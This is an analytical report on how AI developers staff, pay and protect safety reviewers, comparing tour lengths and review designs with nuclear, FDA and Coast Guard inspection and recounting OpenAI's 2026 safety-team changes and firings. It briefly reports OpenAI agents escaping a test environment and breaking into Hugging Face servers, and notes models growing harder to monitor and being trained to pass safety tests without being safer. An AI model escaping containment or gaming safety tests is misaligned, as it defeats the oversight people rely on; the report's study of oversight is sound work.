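| Tour length | Share of tour at full competence (L = 1) | Newcomers a year in an office of 60 | Average building knowledge (h = 2) | Average building knowledge (h = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
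| 2 years | 50% | 30 | 72% | 54% |
| 3 years | 67% | 20 | 62% | 42% |
| 5 years | 80% | 12 | 48% | 28% |
| 6 years | 83% | 10 | 42% | 24% |

Suppose that reviewers are useful only after they have learned the job, and then in proportion to the building knowledge they still have. If the job takes one year to learn and building knowledge halves every two years, the best tour is about three years, and four is nearly as good. If the job takes three years to learn, the best tour is six to seven years, but averaged over the tour, the reviewer is only about a third as useful as in the first case. Under these assumptions, an organization gains much more from training reviewers faster than from finding exactly the right tour length. But the assumptions undervalue career reviewers, since someone who has never built a reactor can still notice that a test result is missing.

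Average building knowledge depends only on the ratio of T to h, so a reviewer loses as much in three years when h is one year as in six years when h is two. In a fast-moving field such as AI, an organization might therefore want very short tours, though they would leave reviewers less time at full competence. When h is one year, cutting a tour from three years to two would raise average building knowledge only from 42 to 54 percent, while the share of time at full competence would fall from 67 to 50 percent and the office would need 50 percent more newcomers.

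Both values of h are guesses, and some knowledge surely lasts longer than either implies. Before the Second World War, a civilian bureau inspected US ships. In 1947, an oil industry witness told Congress that almost all of the bureau's inspectors had been merchant ship officers with 10 to 20 years at sea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Coast Guard's Need for Experienced Marine Safety Personnel* (2019). The industry wanted the civilian bureau back, so the witness had reason to praise it. Still, a former ship's officer would probably remember where crews cut corners long after ships' engines had changed. An AI engineer's knowledge of a particular training method may not last nearly as long.

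### Ways to keep building knowledge current

A reviewer can go back to building for a while without giving up reviewing as a career. Suppose that, with h = 2, a reviewer reviews for three years, builds for six months and then reviews for another three years. If the break fully restores their knowledge, that knowledge averages 62 percent over the six years of reviewing, compared with 42 percent for six years without a break. The break takes about 8 percent of the reviewer's time. Six months may not restore everything, but even a partial recovery would help. The reviewer should spend the break on a project they won't later review.

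Another option is to make building part of the reviewing job. Reviewers could write their own test software or rebuild a small part of the system to see whether the builders' explanation holds up. Suppose this work alone would close half of any gap in their knowledge every g years. Their building knowledge then levels off at h/(h + g), however long they stay. With g = 1, that is 67 percent if h = 2 and 50 percent if h = 1.

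Working on small test systems also gives reviewers evidence that doesn't come from the builders. But it takes time away from reviews, and reviewers may not learn much from it about problems that appear only at full scale.

### When familiarity sets in

Familiarity can affect inspections sooner than tour limits measured in years would suggest. Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017) studied seven years of US Food and Drug Administration inspections of medical device plants in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* Inspection results generally predicted later recalls, but became unreliable as an investigator gained experience with a plant. Compared with an investigator's first visit, the risk of a recall was 21 percent higher on the second and 57 percent higher on the third.

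The figure for third visits is less certain because there were only 171 of them, against 3,197 first visits and 1,285 second visits, according to the online appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*. Investigators might also have returned more often to plants that were already in trouble. The increase in risk did not depend on what the inspection found, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, estimated that rotating investigators could prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20 percent.

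An investigator is unlikely to have made close friends at a plant after one earlier visit. A more likely explanation is that people look less carefully at something they have already checked. Jin and Lee (2018), in *A Tale of Repetition*, found a similar pattern in Florida restaurant inspections. A new inspector reported 13 to 18 percent more violations than the previous one had on a second visit, after allowing for differences in inspectors' strictness. They thought the new inspector was probably paying closer attention.

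If attention is the main problem, a reviewing office can address it without moving anyone to a new job, for example by having two reviewers swap projects for one inspection. But someone new to a complex system such as a reactor may not know where to look, unlike a new restaurant inspector, who already knows what a dirty kitchen looks like. The newcomer may do better alongside a colleague who knows the system. The office could replace one member of a three-person team each year, so that the team always has both a newcomer and someone with at least two years' experience of the project.

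### Changing the project and keeping the reviewer

A reviewer can move to another project and keep working as a reviewer. Limits on how long resident inspectors and audit partners can stay apply to one plant or client, not to a whole career. The Coast Guard's warrant officers, experienced specialists who have risen from the enlisted ranks, also move between ports but remain inspectors or accident investigators until they retire. The inspectors among them spend an average of 8.7 years in that work, according to the Congressional Research Service.

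Suppose reviewing takes a year to learn, and adjusting to each later project takes three months. A reviewer who spends three years on each of three projects is fully competent for 7.5 of the nine years, or 83 percent. Three reviewers who each serve a single three-year tour are fully competent for only six years between them, or 67 percent. An office of 60 would also need about seven newcomers a year with nine-year reviewers, instead of 20 with three-year ones. A six-month building job between projects could keep the nine-year reviewers' technical knowledge current.

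The career reviewer's advantage depends on how much skill carries over between projects. If each new project takes a full year to learn, the career reviewer is also fully competent only 67 percent of the time. The Coast Guard has this problem because an inspector who moves to another port may have to learn a different category of vessel. An organization should therefore move reviewers between similar systems where it can.

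Changing projects does not prevent reviewers from sharing their company's outlook, and a reviewer who has worked on every project may share it more than someone who has seen only one. At a company with one dominant project, reviewers can move only to another part of the same system.

A long reviewing career also has to appeal to good engineers. The Congressional Research Service describes a decades-old belief among Coast Guard officers that specializing in marine safety makes promotion harder, especially at senior levels. In 2019 the Coast Guard was promising to make marine safety an attractive long-term career. It had made similar promises ten years earlier, and the Congressional Research Service could not tell what the Coast Guard had accomplished since then.

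## How do AI companies staff, pay and promote people in safety work?

AI companies offer their safety staff salaries of several hundred thousand dollars and shares in the company. This is far more than the US Coast Guard can offer its ship inspectors, though it has tried for decades to make inspection an attractive career. But at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, safety teams have repeatedly closed or changed leaders. In the fall of 2026 the company also fired three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust.

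### Four kinds of safety work

| Kind of work | What people do | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Study how models behave and train them to do what their developers intend | Mostly building |
| Dangerous-capability testing | Find out whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, for example | Assessing |
| Safeguards engineering | Make filters, monitoring systems and closed environments for running models | Building |
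| Review before release | Judge whether the test results and safeguards are good enough | Assessing |

Many jobs combine building and assessing. In its job notice *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026), Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, seeks someone to run experiments that help "understand and steer" powerful AI systems. A researcher may discover that a model deceives its users, which is assessing, and then spend a month training the deception away, which is building.

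Anthropic's Frontier Red Team both studies what AI systems can do and builds defenses, according to Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Emerging Risks)*. The team is part of the company's policy organization, so its managers probably aren't responsible for finishing the next model's training on time.

Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) reports that the team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes several layers of safeguards, including monitoring and closed test environments. That summer, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment. People who design a safeguard have some reason to believe in it, so each layer needs a check by someone who didn't build it.

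These kinds of work probably lead to different careers. Alignment researchers know how to train models, so they can move fairly easily to a team that makes models more capable. Safeguards engineers could move to product work. People who test for biological or cyber risks have skills that governments and outside evaluators want. Reviewers have the least to show a future employer, because much of what they read is confidential and their best result is preventing an accident.

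### What the jobs pay

In March 2026 Anthropic advertised its alignment science job in San Francisco at $350,000 to $500,000 a year. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science, London* (2026) offered £250,000 to £270,000. OpenAI offered $380,000 to $500,000, plus equity, for a job researching the safety of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to develop better AI systems.

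OpenAI offered $325,000 plus equity for a threat modeler in Preparedness, who would work out how someone could use a model to do serious harm. That is below the bottom of the researcher's range. The gap could mean that the company values assessment less than research, but two job notices are weak evidence, and the jobs may require different amounts of experience.

Safety researchers don't appear to accept low salaries for the sake of the cause. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026) advertised a salary of $350,000 on the recruitment site Fast AI Jobs, where the median for 89 research engineer jobs was $300,000. It would be more useful to compare the pay, including equity, of Anthropic's safety researchers with that of the people who make its models more capable.

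In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a head of Preparedness at $555,000 a year plus equity, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that the job would be stressful (Fortune, 2025). The duties included setting risk thresholds and determining when a model needed more safeguards (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The work would inform decisions about whether and how to release new models.

OpenAI's *Head of Preparedness* job notice also mentions performance-related bonuses for eligible employees. Their effect depends on what counts as good performance. Rewarding the early discovery of dangerous flaws would encourage careful assessment, but if the bonus depended on releasing models on schedule, the head of Preparedness would have a reason to approve a model that might be unsafe.

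### Equity as a conflict of interest

Equity gives safety staff a personal stake in the company's commercial success, which a government reviewer on a fixed salary does not have. Anthropic includes equity in the pay package for full-time employees, according to a copy of its job notice on aijobs.app, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*.

Suppose a reviewer holds $1 million in company shares and finds a possible flaw in a major new model. Delaying the release to fix the flaw would lower the share price by 5 percent, costing the reviewer $50,000. Releasing the model anyway might lead to an incident that halves the price and costs the reviewer $500,000. A reviewer who cares only about money will prefer the delay if the chance of an incident is above 10 percent.

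If an incident could kill someone, most people would want a company to delay even when the risk is much lower than one in ten. The share price reflects what an accident would cost shareholders, but not all the harm to everyone else. Equity therefore gives reviewers a reason to prevent scandals that would damage the company, but much less reason to prevent harm the company would never have to pay for.

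A single review will rarely move the share price by 5 percent, and many reviewers would ignore the effect on their own wealth. Equity may matter more when a reviewer is considering disagreeing with the company publicly. Employees usually receive their shares over several years, so anyone who resigns or is fired loses the shares they haven't yet received.

Anthropic also offers "optional equity donation matching," according to GrabJobs' *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*. Someone who plans to donate their shares gains less personally from a high share price, but they may still want the price to rise so that their chosen charity receives more, even if that charity works on AI safety.

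Equity can also influence government reviewers who hope to work for an AI company later, because a public agency can't match the shares a fast-growing company can offer.

### OpenAI's changing safety teams

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Its leaders were Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, and Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Sutskever was an admired builder, so his move into safety work and the promised computing power should have given the team very high standing.

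Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products," according to The Verge's *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken ‘a backseat to shiny products’*. He also said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Like NASA's safety offices, the team depended on other people in the organization for the resources it needed.

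A resignation statement gives one side of a disagreement, but OpenAI closed other teams as well. Miles Brundage, who had advised the company on its readiness for advanced AI, left in October 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was reassigning his team's staff and that he had faced problems over research he wanted to publish. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI dissolved another team, Mission Alignment, in February 2026, and that its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and resigned that July.

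That month OpenAI also put its safety and research teams under one leader, Mia Glaese, with the new title of Vice President of Research and Safety. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second such merger in less than two years. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving after two years in the job, and Saachi Jain took over on an interim basis.

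Glaese reports to Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, according to the commentary *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*. It quotes Chen explaining to staff that OpenAI was training models much faster and that release cycles had "come down greatly." Safety staff who work closely with researchers may find problems early enough to fix them. But if they want to delay a model and the researchers want to proceed, the disagreement goes to an executive whose main job is research.

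Like OpenAI, Naval Reactors has one person in charge of both the technology and its safety, but its director isn't racing a competitor. OpenAI's arrangement is more like that of the Space Shuttle program, whose manager also had a schedule to keep. In OpenAI's favor, it gave the combined job to Glaese, who already had experience in safety work as head of alignment.

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, and described the move as streamlining before the company sold shares to the public. OpenAI disputed this, telling Constantin, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said separate leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times described much the same division of work and did not withdraw its report.

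The disagreement is mostly about whether these people still form a team, which could affect their careers as well as their work. Members of a separate testing team can be promoted for being good testers. If they are scattered among larger groups, they may have to compete with builders for the approval of a manager who has a model to deliver. Risks that span several subjects, such as a model that uses its hacking skills to improve itself, also need someone in charge of them. Jain could do this, but has many other responsibilities.

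### Who can stop a release?

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a committee for safety decisions. A spokesperson told Obsolete, a publication about AI, that the company put "all governance" of safety under the group in a restructuring before the 2026 merger. Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years, chaired the group.

OpenAI's leaders can override the group. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a comparison of AI companies by an advocacy group, urged OpenAI to end this power. Executives usually have the final say in a company, but this means that the company can release a model even when a senior, well-paid member of the group is right to object.

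The index also criticized Anthropic because version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing serious risks, weakened its commitments to pause development. It asked Anthropic to replace qualitative risk thresholds with numerical ones. Vague thresholds make it harder for reviewers to defend a decision to stop, because a manager can argue that the model hasn't crossed them. Submarine safety auditors have an easier task because they check work against fixed written requirements.

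### Where safety staff come from and where they go

The three researchers OpenAI fired in 2026 had moved between companies, government and outside evaluators. They describe their careers in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. Tomek Korbak had worked at Anthropic on techniques for making language models behave as intended. Jasmine Wang interned at OpenAI in 2019 and returned in 2025 after leading a team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behavior.

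These researchers changed employers but stayed in safety work, so in that respect they were more like inspectors moving between nuclear plants than builders taking a turn as reviewers. They could compare how different organizations handled the same problem. Alignment researchers often train models themselves, so they may also have kept more of their building skills than most inspectors do.

The field is so small that evaluators can have awkward ties to the companies they assess. In November 2026, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* announced that six of its staff would spend four months inside OpenAI. If OpenAI had not fired Balesni, one of Apollo's founding members, the six might have been assessing Balesni's work. They might also hope for jobs at OpenAI, and research on patent examiners suggests that such hopes can make reviewers lenient.

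OpenAI's protocols for these outside assessors cover conflict disclosures and "cool off periods," according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. But a waiting period for individual employees would not address a company's offer to buy the whole organization that assesses it. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), The Information reported that OpenAI had considered paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire, another of the assessors, and that Goodfire had turned it down.

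Some people move between building and assessing. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela led Preparedness, OpenAI's catastrophic-risk team, then became an intern on one of the company's healthcare product teams. "After 11 years since my last commit, I'm back to building," Candela wrote, referring to a saved change to code. OpenAI kept an experienced person but Preparedness lost its leader, though the company told Obsolete that Candela would probably stay involved in Preparedness in some way.

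Sutskever had moved from building OpenAI's models to leading safety research before he left to co-found Safe Superintelligence. Leike joined Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021. Experienced safety researchers who are unhappy can thus join a competitor or start a new organization. That gives them some bargaining power, but their departures may leave their old employer with fewer people willing to object.

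In its job notices, Anthropic describes its researchers as "a single cohesive team" working on a few large projects. That could make it easy for someone to move between capability and safety work, because they already know the people and the code. It would also make it hard to find a reviewer with no ties to a project, or to send one to a different project afterward.

### Why did OpenAI fire three safety researchers?

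In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI fired Korbak, Balesni and Wang.

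OpenAI said three safety researchers it fired had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information," according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026). The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." It did not publish details, but told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

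The researchers gave more specific accounts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected, only verbally, to how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it to the executive within minutes.

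Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, so that people can read a model's written reasoning and notice harmful plans. According to the letter, Balesni removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and discussed the work with board members and senior executives. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. All three deny leaking information for a September news article about whether OpenAI's newest models were becoming harder to monitor.

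Korbak and Wang both acknowledge that OpenAI accused them of mishandling communications or information. They and OpenAI disagree about whether they broke the rules and whether the accusations were the real reason. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while Korbak and colleagues write that policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time." Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the policies and the messages.

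OpenAI has good reasons to protect details of its models and security that could help competitors or hackers. But an employee who works with an outside investigator has to give candid answers, and the company decides afterward whether those answers revealed too much. Boeing's unit members face a similar conflict, because they do work for the government while Boeing controls their pay.

The researchers wrote that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They may have heard this from friends at the company, but they also had an obvious interest in claiming it. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI denied abandoning its safety commitments. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would stop working with METR, but in November it signed agreements with four assessors, including METR. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements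 but argued that they fell short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised in September.

### Is safety work at AI companies prestigious?

There is evidence besides pay that safety work has high standing. Heidecke joined OpenAI as a safety analyst in 2021 and was running safety systems three years later. Balesni, who was not an executive, could discuss policy with the board. Interest in safety also extends well beyond the safety teams. According to the fired researchers' letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed Pacing the Frontier, a 2026 petition about controlling the speed of AI development.

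People who think safety work has low standing at OpenAI can point to the closed teams, the power to override the Safety Advisory Group and the number of leaders who have left. Heidecke and Achiam have left, and Agarwal followed in July 2026. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left after less than a year, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

Departures alone do not show that safety jobs are unusually hard to stay in. The same Axios report describes a change in the leadership of OpenAI's sales organization, so turnover was not limited to safety. Safety leaders also have attractive offers elsewhere, which suggests that the wider industry values their skills. OpenAI could investigate by comparing how long safety staff and similarly senior capability researchers stay at the company, and how many in each group are promoted.

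Frequent changes of leadership can weaken safety work, whatever the reason for them. A head of safety who stays for two years may work on several model releases and learn from some mistakes. But a new leader has to build new relationships with the research managers, and an interim leader may find it especially hard to refuse their requests.

Both sides may be right about different parts of the work. Alignment researchers can earn respect by publishing papers and improving models, and companies compete to hire them. Reviewers need managers to respect their judgment enough to delay a release when a reviewer asks.

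## How could an AI project staff its safety reviews?

An AI developer that wants reviewers with enough skill and authority to delay a model has four main ways to staff its reviews. It can employ permanent reviewers, bring in builders for fixed terms, combine the two, or make review part of every senior engineer's job. An approach that works at a private company may fail in a single national or international project, where reviewers would have no rival developer to join and could say little in public about their work.

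### Four designs

| Design | Standing | Expertise | Risk of capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent corps | Low, unless reviewers have real authority and builders' pay | Practiced at reviewing, but knowledge of current methods fades | Little need for builders' favor, but may depend on their data |
| Builders on tours with a right of return | High, if places are hard to get | Current methods, little practice at reviewing | High, because they return to people they have reviewed |
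| Permanent core plus builders on tours | Respected builders can lend prestige to the core | Each group knows things the other doesn't | Moderate, if the core keeps control of decisions |
| Duty of all senior engineers | The same as senior engineering | Excellent, if they make time for it | High near a deadline, because reviewers also want to finish |

NASA's shuttle safety offices resembled a permanent corps of reviewers, but they relied on funding from the programs they checked. Naval Reactors made review part of engineers' ordinary work, but it wasn't under the commercial pressure that an AI company would face.

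For a private developer, the most promising option looks like a permanent core of reviewers joined by engineers who rotate in temporarily from building roles. INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection body, has a similar mix, but its borrowed engineers never inspect their own employer's plants. A company reviewing its own models can't copy that safeguard, so it has to protect its reviewers' independence in other ways. At a minimum, the permanent reviewers should chair the review panel and hold most of the votes. Safety engineers lost both the chair and most of the votes on NASA's shuttle panel.

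### 120 reviewers among 1,000 staff

Suppose a developer's technical staff consists of 880 builders and 120 reviewers. Sixty of the reviewers are permanent, and the other 60 are builders on two-year tours. Each year 30 builders, or about 3.4 percent, start a tour in review and 30 finish one.

To compare this with other mixes, suppose permanent reviewers stay for ten years. As in the earlier examples of tour length, a newcomer needs a year to become fully competent and takes up a quarter of an experienced reviewer's time until then. All reviewers start with a builder's knowledge, and the useful part of it halves with each year away from building.

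| Makeup of the office | New reviewers each year | Equivalent number of fully competent reviewers | Average building knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| All permanent | 12 | 105 | 14% |
| Half permanent, half on tours | 36 | 75 | 34% |
| All on two-year tours | 60 | 45 | 54% |

In the mixed office, 36 of the 120 reviewers are in their first year. That leaves 84 experienced people, who spend the equivalent of nine full-time jobs teaching. The office falls halfway between the other two on every measure, so any advantage has to come from the two groups working together. An engineer who recently worked in a building role may notice that a training record looks odd, and a veteran reviewer knows what to ask for next. The company would lose this benefit if it put the permanent staff and the visitors on separate teams.

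The tours also change the building side. If 15 percent of former reviewers leave the company each year, their number will eventually level off at 200, when the 30 who leave each year match the 30 who return to building. Nearly a quarter of the builders will then have worked as reviewers, though there will be only about 110 of them after five groups have returned. Former reviewers may take reviews more seriously and prepare better evidence, but they will also know which weaknesses reviewers tend to miss.

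If the company instead made review a duty of its senior engineers, 240 of them would each have to spend half their time on it to match 120 full-time reviewers. If deadlines left them only a fifth of their time, the company would have the equivalent of 48 reviewers. No manager would have cut a budget or closed a team, so the board might not notice the loss.

### Selection, pay and the power to stop a release

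The head of review should choose the 30 builders who start a tour each year, and publish the number of applicants to show how hard the places are to get. A manager could postpone an engineer's tour once, by up to six months, but not refuse it.

The head of review should also write the reviewers' appraisals. It would be better to assess reviewers by having a second reviewer independently repeat a sample of their work, then comparing the findings, than by counting objections, which would reward trivial complaints. Counting approvals would be even worse. Builders could correct factual errors in an appraisal but would have no say in the rating.

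Reviewers need the same pay grades as builders, and their bonuses should not depend on a release date. During an engineer's tour as a reviewer, the company could replace new share awards with cash of equal value. This would reduce the reviewer's financial interest in a release but not remove it, because they would still own shares from earlier years. The company could also promise that anyone it dismisses during a safety dispute will keep receiving shares until an outside arbitrator has heard the case.

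Arranging a reviewer's next job is harder. Suppose the 880 builders work in five divisions of 176. A reviewer who comes from one division and has agreed in advance to join another after the tour could review the work of the remaining three. But if all five divisions contribute to the same flagship model, everyone on a tour has a conflict of interest. Then the builders on tours could investigate the flagship model, while only permanent reviewers voted on its release. To keep the tours attractive, the company could give these builders the power to halt an unsafe experiment, where a mistaken decision might set work back by days rather than delay a launch.

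The head of review should be able to block a release, and only an independent committee of the board should be able to overrule a block. The committee would have to give its reasons in writing and attach the reviewers' objections. It might have a week to decide, so that an unnecessary block would not last long, but the block should stand if the committee misses the deadline.

A company has a reason to hire enough safety reviewers if an unfinished review blocks the release. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for federal testing had the opposite default. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the government evaluator could not block a model, and that developers could release one if the evaluator didn't finish on time. An understaffed evaluator would therefore not delay a release.

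### One project and no rival employer

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) contains the most detailed proposal for safety review in a single government project. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. Hastings-Woodhouse draws on interviews with experts and takes no position on whether the US government should centralize AGI development.

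Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or reject major decisions, such as training a new model or giving one wider permissions. A specialized internal audit team would examine how the project manages risk. Staff could also raise safety concerns through a dissent channel that has to resolve them as well as record them. A representative would argue the case so that the person who raised the concern could stay anonymous.

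Anonymity might not last long. If only six people understand a training method, their manager can probably guess who objected to it. At a private company, someone who loses such a dispute can look for work at a competitor or an outside evaluator. A reviewer in a secret project might have no similar job to go to and be unable to show anyone their best work. They would also lose the chance to impress an outside employer, a chance that seems to have made some Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers tougher.

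If the project had no competitors, reviewers would not be lenient in the hope of getting a job at another developer. But the project's own leaders would have more power over reviewers' careers, because they would control nearly every good job in the field. Giving builders the right to return to their old roles after a tour in safety review would make this worse, since they would all go back to the same small group of managers.

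Another organization, such as a national laboratory or a safety regulator, could employ the permanent reviewers and guarantee them a job afterward. Congress could fund that organization separately from the project. Builders on tours would advise the permanent staff but not vote. The weakness of this arrangement is that if all advanced AI development took place inside the project, the outside employer could not give its staff recent building experience. It could run its own smaller research program, which would be expensive but would also let reviewers check some results themselves.

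The board would have a similar problem, since nearly everyone qualified to sit on it might have worked for the project and absorbed its assumptions. Congress could reserve some seats for experts from fields such as nuclear safety, who would know less about AI but have no ties to the project.

An international project could borrow reviewers from its member governments. Much like INPO's peer evaluators, they would have jobs to return to outside the control of the project's leaders. However, a government might tell its reviewers to approve a model because it wanted the economic benefits, or to block one because it feared falling behind. Mixing nationalities on every panel would make such interference harder. Governments might also use the posts to learn secrets, so some would probably try to restrict what foreign reviewers could see.

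Fast reporting would give reviewers in either kind of project a better chance of acting in time. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests adapting CRITIC, a US system for sending urgent intelligence to top officials, including the President. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. An AI version could send warnings to the board, the auditors and the risk monitors at the same time, so that no manager could hold them back, though the recipients could still fail to act.

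### Where the comparison with older programs fails

An AI safety reviewer often has to work out what to test and whether the result means anything, so much of the job is research. A submarine auditor, by comparison, can check a valve's paperwork against a written requirement. The independent evaluator METR, for example, reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). It drew on five passages left out of the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Most of this work is judging an argument, and two competent reviewers could reasonably disagree about it, which makes a lenient reviewer harder to identify than an inspector who ignores a missing test record.

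The requirements are also unsettled. Hastings-Woodhouse found that the danger thresholds in developers' safety policies were not always well defined, and that no policy or standard was precise enough for a government project. Until more precise ones exist, the people who write the requirements will have a lot of influence over the reviews. A company could put permanent reviewers in charge of the requirements and have builders on tours look for loopholes in them.

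Training methods can go out of date within months, so an engineer finishing a two-year tour as a reviewer may know little about how the company trained its latest model. A company could have reviewers spend one day a week on small training projects instead of shortening the tour.

There may also be too few qualified people. If only 150 of the 880 builders know enough about training large models, a scheme that moves 30 a year takes a fifth of them. Outside demand is growing too, because California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, as Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Companies, governments and independent evaluators will compete for many of the same people.

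In most older programs, managers could be glad when an inspector became a better builder. In AI, a safety researcher who learns why a model fails may return to building and use that knowledge to make the next model more powerful. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, argued that developers need to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on the risks can keep up. If that is right, sending skilled people back to capability work has a drawback. A steady tour scheme doesn't increase the number of builders, because as many leave as return, but it could make them more effective. Returning reviewers could also help their teams train models to pass the safety tests without making them safer. The company should therefore keep some of its tests from everyone who will go back to building.

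AI agents now write most of the code at the leading developers, so an engineer can spend two years in a building role and write very little code. The engineer still learns to direct agents and notice their mistakes, and a reviewer needs both skills. But supervising agents may not teach someone why a training run goes wrong. Companies could ask engineers being considered for a review tour to do a small project largely without agents.

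Agents also make the size of the workforce a poor guide to how many reviewers a developer needs. If agents let the 880 builders run ten times as many experiments, the 120 reviewers will have a tenth as much time for each one. The reviewers can use agents too, but an agent based on the model under review may miss the same problems that model does. A reviewer would need a different model, or a simpler tool, to check the agent's conclusions.

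### Should safety staff sit with the builders?

"Embedding" can mean putting a developer's own safety staff on the teams that build models, or letting evaluators from another organization work inside the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) favors evaluators with "employee-like access" and lists their use among five principles for legislation. Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators.

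The main argument for either arrangement is that people close to the work find problems sooner. Hastings-Woodhouse expects the technical teams that work directly with models to see a new danger first. A model could cause serious harm while a company is still training it or using it internally, before any review for public release. Reviewers who work apart from those teams and wait for a formal report may learn of the danger too late.

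But Hastings-Woodhouse also wants some reviewers kept separate, with one team managing risks and another estimating the probability of a catastrophe at each stage of development. People responsible for managing a risk may be reluctant to give their own manager an estimate high enough to stop the project.

Banks and other large companies often divide risk management into "three lines of defense." The people running the business control its risks, a specialist risk office checks them, and internal auditors check both and report to the board. Each group is meant to catch what the others miss. If three independent checks each miss a flaw 20 percent of the time, all three will miss it only 0.8 percent of the time. But if they all rely on the same faulty test result, they may all miss the flaw, and the chance of a miss stays at 20 percent. An AI developer therefore gains little from separate review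 teams unless they also have separate evidence.

Supporters of embedding can reply that separation cuts reviewers off from evidence. METR learned much more about Anthropic's report than a reader of the public version could, but it still depended on the company's answers. Access to the company may not be enough either. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how outside evaluators' access can produce useful results. A reviewer who sat beside the builders but had no computing power to run tests would still have to take much of what the builders said on trust.

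Others doubt that companies should choose their own reviewers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI safety claims still rely on tests by the companies or by vendors they select. It proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf questions whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the commercial race when he proposed slowing it down. Amodei's interest in the outcome is a reason to let someone else choose and pay embedded evaluators, though it doesn't make embedding them a bad idea.

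A company can get much of the benefit of both embedded and independent review by seating reviewers with the builders but having someone outside the building team decide their appraisals, pay and next jobs. Reviewers would still tend to pick up the builders' outlook through daily contact. To limit this, the company could move reviewers between building teams and have a colleague who doesn't work with the builders repeat some of their reviews. In a single project with one main model, moving reviewers between teams would help less, and outside reviewers would matter more.

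### What the commitments and bills of 2026 specify

In September 2026, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all three. The committee would hear directly from the internal team and the outside auditor, which should make it harder for executives to hide bad news.

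The accord's four layers assign duties but don't set how long reviewers serve, what they are paid or which jobs they can take afterward. A company could staff the internal team with career reviewers or with engineers borrowed from building roles for three months at a time.

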